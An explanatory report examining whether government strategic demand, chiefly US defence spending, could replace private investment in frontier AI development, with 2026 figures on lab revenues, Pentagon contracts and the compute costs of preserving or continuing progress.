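# Could state strategic demand keep frontier AI progressing without commercial returns?

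## What does the question assume about who pays for frontier AI?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the work of building its successors. A few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of that work. Private money pays for it, from customers who use the models and investors who expect commercial returns, meaning revenue and profit, later.

States also buy AI. Some of what they buy is ordinary office software, but some reflects strategic demand, meaning a state's willingness to pay for a technology for military power, intelligence or internal control, whether or not it earns money. If private funding for frontier AI ran short, could strategic demand replace it, and would the models keep improving?

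As of late 2026, private funding for frontier AI has not run short. Commercial revenue is large, and Anthropic is profitable on some measures, though OpenAI spends far more than it takes in and relies on investors' capital. The question is therefore about a shortfall that may never happen. It still matters because the companies have promised to buy far more computing power than their current sales could pay for.

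### How sales turn into better models

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Chips in data centres supply it. In training, a program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model does better on a huge body of text and practice tasks. Development compute includes both training and the many experiments researchers run before they commit to a big training run. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

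Only inference, which is running a model for users, earns money directly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens, the small pieces of data a model processes, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Companies pay for development compute in the hope that the next model will earn money.

The two uses support each other. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings revenue, revenue brings compute, and compute brings better AI. Sales revenue pays for some chips directly, and investors pay for many more because they treat this year's sales as evidence about later ones. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft then build data centres and rent them to the labs on multi-year contracts. With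 more compute, the labs can run more experiments and train larger models, and if the results are good, customers buy more.

Much of the investment in frontier AI depends on expected revenue, because someone has to order chips and buildings well before the customers arrive. So far, the revenue has followed. OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. You and Bye link this to coding agents, which crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

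Revenue doesn't track progress closely, though, because it also grows as more people take up existing models. You and Bye expect that sales would almost certainly keep rising for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. Strong sales therefore don't prove that capability is advancing, and a lab with enough capital can keep advancing for some time despite poor sales.

### Three claims inside "keep progressing"

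People who say that governments would keep AI going may mean any of three things, and the price differs enormously between them.

The most modest option is preservation, which keeps capability about where it is. A state pays to keep today's best models running, replaces chips as they wear out, and employs enough engineers to retain the knowledge.

Continuation is much more demanding, because the state would have to fund each new generation of models at roughly the pace the market sustained, and so far each generation has needed more development compute than the one before. This is full decoupling, where the pace of capability progress no longer depends on commercial returns.

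Acceleration would require the state to outspend private investors or to get more progress from each dollar than they did. That would be hard, because the comparison is with an investment boom.

Preservation and continuation are far apart, and a state that paid for slower progress would get something in between. Evidence for one claim is also weak support for the others. A defence contract that saves a supplier from bankruptcy is evidence for preservation, but not for any particular pace of progress. A ministry that buys a million subscriptions to an existing chatbot doesn't fund a better one unless the seller spends the proceeds on development.

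### What the labs earned and lost in 2026

The usual measure of the labs' sales is the run rate, or annualized revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

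When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than the revenue it books that year. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial site, gives two examples, relaying reporting by Bloomberg. OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, half the run rate it was forecasting for the end of that year. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in 2025, when its published run rate was above $9 billion.

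The two labs also count cloud sales differently, so the $105 billion total combines figures that aren't directly comparable. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI, on certain partner sales, books only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. OpenAI's run rate in early October was $50 billion by its own method, but a figure of $70 billion had circulated because someone had "grossed up" the number to match Anthropic's method. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), citing Anthropic's confidential prospectus, reports that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each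 dollar. The choice of method changes reported revenue but not profit, because the partner's cut is deducted either way. Profit and cash are better guides to who can pay for compute.

On those, Anthropic is close to covering its costs from revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and had taken $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating margin of 15% excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay,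 down from 19% a quarter earlier. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, but it doesn't use up cash that could buy compute, so the adjusted figure is more useful here.

Anthropic's cash figures also show that, for now, customers are covering most of its costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes with some surprise that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while its capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was only $482 million. Capital expenditure was low because other companies had built most of the data centres Anthropic rents. By Tully's account, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute costs in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 two quarters later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company had raised $141 billion over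 its lifetime and still held $131 billion.

OpenAI, by contrast, took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter. But at the end of November OpenAI's revenue run rate was still near $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130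 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last a little under three years at that rate.

Both labs rely on the companies that build the data centres. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter. He thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Frontier AI does not account for all of this. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, which serves all kinds of customers. Still, these firms have been spending profits from advertising, shopping and office software on AI infrastructure, which makes them a third source of private money alongside the labs' customers and investors. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $62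 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

### What a shortfall would look like

It is implausible in late 2026 that nobody would pay for AI, which is one reading of "without commercial returns". Customers spend close to $10 billion a month on two companies' models and, if You and Bye are right about diffusion, would keep spending even if the models stopped improving. Some of that revenue is less secure than it looks. According to 龙's article on the prospectus, two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers have no long-term contract. These customers could cut back quickly, but revenue would fall to zero only if something much more unusual happened, such as a legal ban.

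It is much easier to imagine revenue falling short of spending commitments. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the latter sum is a little over $100 billion a year, before salaries and other costs, for a company with a run rate of $81 billion. OpenAI's compute commitments stood at about $750 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, against a run rate of $50 billion. Either company could get into trouble without losing a single customer if its sales grow too slowly to cover these commitments. Anthropic's customers can mostly leave when they like, but Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, by value, of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals listed in its first public prospectus.

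Investors can also withdraw of their own accord, and within weeks. There were signs of this in early December 2026, when OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the target and its asking valuation. When news of its flat sales came out, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 8% in a day and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%. According to Forlini, a bruising Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also hurt the mood. But investors have become more selective rather than left, as Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut a few weeks earlier.

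The most plausible shortfall combines the last two. Revenue stays large but falls behind the compute commitments, investors notice, and the capital that was covering the difference becomes scarce or expensive. This would affect OpenAI before Anthropic, because OpenAI depends on fresh capital and Anthropic, so far, mostly does not.

Labs short of money would probably cut development before inference, since inference brings in the cash. Customers would keep paying for today's models to run, so preservation would need little or no help from the state. The shortfall would instead affect the next generation of models. In this most likely case, state money would therefore make a difference mainly to continuation and acceleration, the two expensive claims. A disorderly bankruptcy that scattered a lab's staff and chips would be an exception, because a modest sum from a defence ministry might then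 save much of what would otherwise be lost.

### The 2025 argument that defence money would catch failing firms

The idea of a military backstop drew some brief interest in late 2025, when many commentators expected a crash. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* argued that AI was a bubble. It cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the AI build-out required $500 billion of data centres a year, that companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to fund it, and that they would probably fall $800 billion short. It also cited MIT research in which 95% of companies got no return from their trials of generative AI, and it pointed to circular deals such as Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a buyer of Nvidia's chips. It argued that a crash would leave little behind because AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, whereas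 the optical fibre of the dot-com boom lasted for decades and newcomers bought it cheaply.

Two former heads of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center disagreed in Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?* about whether AI is in a bubble. Jack Shanahan, who founded the centre, thought it was and saw an opportunity for the Pentagon. Executives who would normally hesitate to take government work might welcome a reliable source of funds once their commercial prospects faded. That would make the Pentagon something like an anchor customer, a buyer whose steady orders keep a supplier in business when other demand is too small. His successor, Michael Groen, rejected the word "bubble" and expected an ordinary shakeout, with some losers. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that there would be much cheap technology to buy,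 because AI software and hardware become outdated without constant upgrades. He thought laid-off scientists and engineers would be more valuable.

Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* suggested that defence organisations might take over basic AI research for their own purposes, as American military agencies had done in the field's early decades. It also raised doubts about this, because Washington had the capital but its support for basic science was waning, and China, India or the Gulf states might step in instead.

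None of them predicted that defence money would keep frontier AI moving at its commercial pace. Shanahan was talking about whether firms would survive, and Wallin about hiring. The Nextgov analyst came closest, but he assumed that development would slow if the bubble burst. Their forecasts imply that defence money would preserve what already exists or support a smaller research programme with military aims.

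Revenue in 2026 undercut the premise that customers were getting nothing for their money. The two labs' combined run rate more than tripled by August, and one company raised $81 billion on the stock market, which suggests its opportunities were not evaporating. The arithmetic behind the Bain estimate has held up better. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, a tenth of the revenue in Bain's estimate, while the four big builders alone were already spending well over Bain's $500 billion. Data centres and chips serve for several years, so one year's sales need not match one year's construction, but the gap is wide, and closing it depends on forecast growth. Talk of a bubble returned in the autumn, after OpenAI's run rate turned out to be $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI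 Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

The boom has also made a government rescue more expensive. In 2025, Shanahan could imagine government contracts saving struggling companies. A year later, the most likely candidate for rescue was OpenAI, which had $130 billion on its balance sheet and an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter.

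## What do governments buy now, and is it frontier capability?

Outside China, the biggest government buyer of AI is almost certainly the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department. If strategic demand could replace private money, the department's current purchases should show some sign of it. For now, it mostly rents models that the labs built for other customers and pays contractors to fit AI into its own systems. It has asked Congress for far more money, but much of that would go to drones.

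### Counting federal contracts

The most widely quoted figures come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The government had legally committed, or "obligated", $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion if agencies used every option. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value and about three-quarters of the contracts.

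Suppliers can count only on the money committed, not on the contract ceilings. The contracts allow for nearly $13 of spending for every dollar committed, up from about $7 in the 2024 edition of the count and $1.40 in the 2022 edition. Part of the increase is expected, because new contracts start out mostly unspent. But the 2024 edition, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), also found 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each on which the government had committed nothing. Together they come to $4.1 billion, about nine-tenths of all the potential value in that edition. The researchers suspected that officials had set these contracts at the largest amount they had authority to sign for, in case they wanted to spend it later. In 2026, most of the potential value is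 still in contracts where the agency prices each order separately, so a bank would not lend a lab much against it.

Brookings pages also give different starting points for the growth. Denford and colleagues report that obligated funds rose 966%, from $675 million in the 2024 edition to $7.2 billion. A month later, in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza gave the 2024 figure as $355 million but kept the 966%, although the rise from that figure would be over 1,900%. The $355 million is the potential value from the 2022 edition, so this looks like a copying error. The original 2024 report gives $675 million, as does IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a later account of the same data.

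Even from the right base, 966% is not a yearly growth rate, because the latest edition covers about thirty months. The 2024 total also appears to include older contracts, since that edition lists 657 Defense Department contracts but only 489 new ones across the whole government. The $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year if spread evenly over the latest edition's thirty months.

A keyword search misses any cloud contract whose description doesn't mention AI, and it can catch contracts that have little to do with AI. In the earliest batch, AI Solutions had the most contracts of any vendor, 69, and some may have matched only on the company's name. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, reports $5.6 billion of AI obligations over the three fiscal years, with growth of only 6% over the period.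 The two counts differ widely on growth and on the early years, but both imply that the federal government commits roughly two or three billion dollars a year, about what OpenAI and Anthropic together sell in ten days.

The 98.9% figure is also a share of contract ceilings, which can differ from the share of money committed. In the 2024 edition, the Defense Department had 95% of potential value but, according to Time, only 83% of committed money ($557 million of $675 million).

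Much of this money probably never reaches a frontier lab. On the new contracts in the 2024 edition, agencies had committed $366 million to professional, scientific and technical services, a category that includes consulting, engineering and contract research, and $17 million to the information category. (The 2026 report repeats these amounts, so they can't be a breakdown of the $7.2 billion.) The vendors are better evidence of where the money goes. Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture had entered the market by 2024, and by 2026 large established vendors dominated it. Companies like these mostly build systems around models trained by others.

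### What the Pentagon gets

The simplest purchase is access to existing models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use approved versions of commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini was available from the start, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) cites a top official's higher number for a single week, so these figures are approximate.

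Before the portal, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and the official described their models as "homebrew", built at the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Adoption rose sharply when the department switched to commercial models, a switch that moved the state further away from building its own.

Giving all 3 million of the department's personnel a $20-a-month office subscription would cost $720 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, could raise the bill a lot because they can use far more compute than a chatbot. Staff had created 100,000 of them by April, but the department is already worried about running out of compute.

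The War Department is also buying access to AI for secret work. In May 2026, its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the developer Reflection. The stated purposes include combining data and supporting decisions in complex operations. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department was not telling Congress or the public how it uses these tools. Deploying AI on classified networks does not by itself pay for the development of a better model.

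With adaptation, the buyer also pays to connect a finished model to its own data and procedures, or to tune it for its own tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agents for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, under 1% of the potential value in the Brookings count. Some adaptation is fairly shallow. The department describes ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, as tailored to the needs of "warfighters", but its first uses are planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

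The largest sums are for weapons. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, an office that tests drones and similar systems with US commandos. The office had $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so the request is about 240 times as large. The acting comptroller gave a similar figure at the budget briefing, $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) (DefenseScoop, 2026). Most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, and Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on it a bet.

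Drones need AI, for instance to navigate when jamming cuts the link to an operator. But that software has to run on a small chip inside the aircraft, and it can be limited to narrow tasks. Much of a drone budget goes on hardware such as airframes, batteries and warheads. A state could spend the whole $54.6 billion and add very little to frontier AI.

One other item in the 2027 request might be different. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". That is about as much as OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The label could cover data centres, secure hosting, licences for existing models or the training of a government-owned one. The government could use data centres to develop models, while licences would only give it more access to existing ones. The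 drone money and the arsenal also probably overlap with the $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in the War Department's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, so adding all these figures together would count some dollars twice. A budget request is also weaker evidence than even a contract ceiling, because it doesn't commit anyone to spending the money.

Apart from the arsenal, there is little sign of federal money for new frontier models. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) puts federal AI research and development at $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, down from $2.3 billion, with another $988 million in related programmes. The actual decline may be smaller, because agencies have usually spent more than they requested. The work includes datasets, testbeds, the security of AI systems and collaboration between people and AI,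 which are useful to AI research but don't involve training a frontier model.

### Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department

Intelligence agencies may buy more than the contract counts suggest. The US government publishes the total size of its intelligence budget but no figure for AI, and a search of public contract descriptions would miss most secret purchases. The public evidence concerns access to companies' models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude had been the first model of its kind on classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Pentagon plans to put frontier models on the network that carries top-secret intelligence and into its most restricted programmes. GovWin IQ's analyst expected the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, to be an early user of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for advanced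 cyber work. A secret development programme is still possible, but it would be hard to hide at frontier scale because training needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has a stronger claim to be building frontier-scale capacity. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and a separate $1 billion partnership with the chip maker AMD at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. These machines could train large models, but their main purpose is scientific research. The department planned them as partnerships in which companies share the costs and the computing time, so if private capital were no longer available, it would have to pay more of the cost itself.

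### How much of the labs' revenue is public money?

The best evidence on Anthropic's government sales comes from its lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*, relaying Reuters, summarises the court filings. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and more than $150 million of recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Its total revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the public sector's share would have been around 4%. Anthropic's run rate has since reached $81 billion, and $500 million is 0.6% of that.

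The executives were trying to show a judge how much the blacklisting would hurt, so they had little reason to understate these sums. Anthropic's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected it would reach several billion dollars within five years. Even $5 billion would be a small part of the company's current sales, let alone its sales in five years.

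Anthropic's accounts also put a rough limit on secret government purchases, because payments under a secret contract still count towards the company's revenue. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a research site on private companies. Secret purchases could still total more than that, because Anthropic may count each agency as a separate customer and some agencies buy through contractors.

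OpenAI, Google and xAI don't appear to have disclosed a comparable share. If OpenAI received the full $200 million from its 2025 Pentagon contract in a single year, that would be about 0.6% of the revenue it expected for 2026. SpaceX differs because the government is a major customer of the company as a whole. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes the company's government work as mainly rocket launches and satellites, including 11 of the 12 larger national security launches in 2025. Profits from launches could help pay for xAI's models. The government would then be supporting a frontier lab without having decided to, and SpaceX could stop funding the models at any time.

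### Sovereign AI in Europe and the Gulf

Many other governments want "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres that a foreign country can't switch off. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that rising tension is pushing governments towards domestic suppliers, even when those suppliers cost more or are less mature. This is fairly pure strategic demand, but these governments want independence and accept weaker models to get it.

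In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The part closest to the frontier is a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Both figures are fundraising targets rather than money spent. Gigafactories on that scale could train serious models, but companies would have to supply much of the capital, so a shortfall in commercial returns would hurt the European plan too.

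Gulf states mostly take part as investors. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was a founding funder of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. They said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years but, again, had not yet secured that sum. A state fund that buys into such a venture usually wants a financial return, so it might leave if private investors do. It might also stay for influence or access to chips. Its past investments don't show which it would do, because so far both the financial and strategic motives have favoured investing.

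Strategic demand also attracts private capital. Bego puts private investment in defence in 2025 at more than $48 billion, with large funding rounds for companies working on AI and autonomous drones. These investors are betting that governments will become customers, so their investment still depends on expected returns.

Bego considers what governments would do if investors lost faith in AI, and sees two possibilities. Strategic rivalry might lead them to support the market, prolonging heavy spending. Or attention might shift from expensive frontier models to cheap open ones that are good enough. The second seems more likely for Europe and other middle powers, because they have no frontier lead to protect and a cheap model they can run themselves already gives them most of the independence they want.

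### Do security users need the best model?

Cyber operations are the strongest case for buying frontier AI, because attackers and defenders compete over the same software and a small advantage can decide who gets in. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A seven-month lead matters a lot against targets that have not yet fixed their software. In April, the US government was reconsidering its ban on Anthropic's products as Mythos caught officials' attention. President Trump said the company could "be of great use". This is decent evidence that some officials will accept a supplier they dislike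 to get the best model.

The Pentagon's earlier behaviour, however, suggests that it does not always insist on the most capable model. *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (Axios, 2026) cites insiders as saying that Claude was "vastly better" for warfare than anything else on the market and that rivals might need months to come close. A senior official had conceded in February that competing models "are just behind". The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic anyway, in a dispute over limits on how it could use Claude. The insiders, who were anonymous, may have exaggerated, and the department may have expected other labs to catch up soon. Either way, it judged that a model slightly behind the frontier, from a more compliant supplier, would be good enough.

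Intelligence analysis falls in between. A better model can read more intercepted material and make connections that a weaker one would miss, and an analyst can check its answer before anyone acts on it. But a convincing mistake is harmful if it reaches a commander, and a more capable model that still makes such mistakes needs the same checking. When a model is used in a weapon, there may be no time to check its output. A military buyer might sensibly prefer an older model whose failures are well understood to a new one that is better on average.

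Secure hosting also makes it hard for governments to stay at the frontier. In December 2025, officials said that other labs' models would soon join Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the company's June estimate. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT arrived on the last day of August, after months of security testing. That release was for unclassified work. Later versions may get through faster now that OpenAI has been through the process once, but the Pentagon isn't getting much benefit from the newest models if it needs most of a year to admit a well-known chatbot.

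The Pentagon is also short of compute. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that "we don't have the capacity", and that the department needed models of the right size for each job to cut the cost of inference. A small model is enough for travel forms, and a drone or a field radio can only run a small one. Labs often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so buyers of small models still benefit from frontier work. But one good large model could be used to train small ones for years, and a buyer trying to use smaller models is unlikely to be an anchor customer for the next giant one.

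Fear of a rival's lead is different because it doesn't depend on any particular use. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Someone who believes this will want the best models to exist in their own country even if most Pentagon staff never need them. Of all the reasons here, this one could most plausibly justify spending on the scale that frontier AI requires. But it requires only a lead over the rival, so if a funding crash slowed American and Chinese labs alike, a much smaller programme might preserve that lead. So far the Pentagon has barely had to pay for that lead, because private investors have covered the cost.

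## What would a state have to pay to replace private money?

If private investors stopped paying, the cost of replacing them would depend on what a government wanted to preserve. Keeping one lab at its present level would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Keeping that lab's computing power growing at the current pace would cost hundreds of billions a year within two years. Funding everything the industry builds worldwide would cost nearly as much as the main US defence bill, and probably more in 2027.

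The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, which the committee puts at 3.22% of GDP. The total excludes nuclear weapons and military construction, and it is not yet law. Nearly all of the money already has a use, such as pay, operations, weapons or research. The $92 billion that the committee added to the administration's discretionary request, for munitions, drones, ships and other priorities, is a better guide than the total to what Congress might find for something new.

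### Keeping one lab at its present level

Anthropic's costs are the easiest to estimate because it has published accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Doubling it gives an annual figure of $17.9 billion, or 1.7% of the Senate bill. Anthropic previewed Mythos during those months, so that much compute was evidently enough to keep one lab at the frontier and serve its customers.

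The compute figure is an upper bound on what Anthropic spent on development compute, because it also covers inference. According to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models. The whole lab cost nearly twice as much as the compute, since revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply total operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year. A state could avoid some of the other costs, such as marketing and the cut that cloud companies take on sales. But it might have to spend more cash on staff, because researchers would not accept shares in a company whose value had collapsed.

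The price has also risen a lot since June. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. At that rate, they would cost $39.5 billion a year, or 3.7% of the Senate bill. Nolan reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion annualized ($62 billion without the non-cash donation charges). OpenAI's compute costs even more. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

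A government that took over a failing lab would also take over its contracts. Anthropic usually orders its compute a year to a year and a half before it needs it, which leaves little room to cut costs in the short run. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare this to an airline that must pay for leased aircraft even when seats are empty. Sacra puts the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. A government that honoured all these contracts would pay far more than it would cost to keep the lab at its current size, because Anthropic signed them in order to grow.

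### How much of the compute goes on development?

If customers kept paying for inference, the state would need to cover only development. Labs rarely publish how their spending divides between the two. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60% to 40%. Epoch AI calls the result somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports and the inference figure is calculated from a reported gross margin of 40%.

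Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion can now be partly checked against Anthropic's accounts. Compute cost the company $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It cost at least another $2.9 billion in the last quarter if, as Tully found, revenue covered less than 70 cents of each dollar of compute costs. That makes at least $7.3 billion for the year, a little above Epoch AI's total.

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Development took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's. But both had very few sales, so the high shares mostly reflect a lack of customers to serve.

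The share of Anthropic's compute bill spent on development may not have fallen in 2026, even as sales took off, because serving customers must have become much cheaper. At the 2025 margin, inference for the third quarter's customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin of 85%. If that figure compares revenue with the compute used to serve customers, inference cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter and left 74% of the compute bill for development. Companies calculate margins in different ways, so 74% is best treated as the high end.

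If development accounts for 60% to 74% of Anthropic's compute spending, it costs $24–29 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. That is a little over half of the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for its "sovereign AI arsenal", so the US government could clearly afford it. The money would also do more than preserve what already exists, because a lab with a constant supply of development compute can still train new models and find better methods.

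### Keeping the growth going

Growth is much harder to pay for. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year and that Anthropic's is growing fourfold, from $433 million in 2023. At those rates, Anthropic's annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to $160 billion in one year and over $600 billion in two. OpenAI's would rise from $50 billion to $150 billion and then $450 billion. Paying only for Anthropic's development, at 60% of its total, would cost about $95 billion after one year and $380 billion after two.

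Those are extrapolations, but Anthropic has already signed contracts for much of the next year's growth. Not counting any new deals, the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is about three times what its compute cost over the previous twelve months.

Better chips reduce the cost slightly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a lab that wants four times the computing power has to spend only about 3.1 times as much. A state could also settle for the slower growth of the industry as a whole. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With chips improving by 30% a year, matching that growth would mean roughly doubling spending every year.

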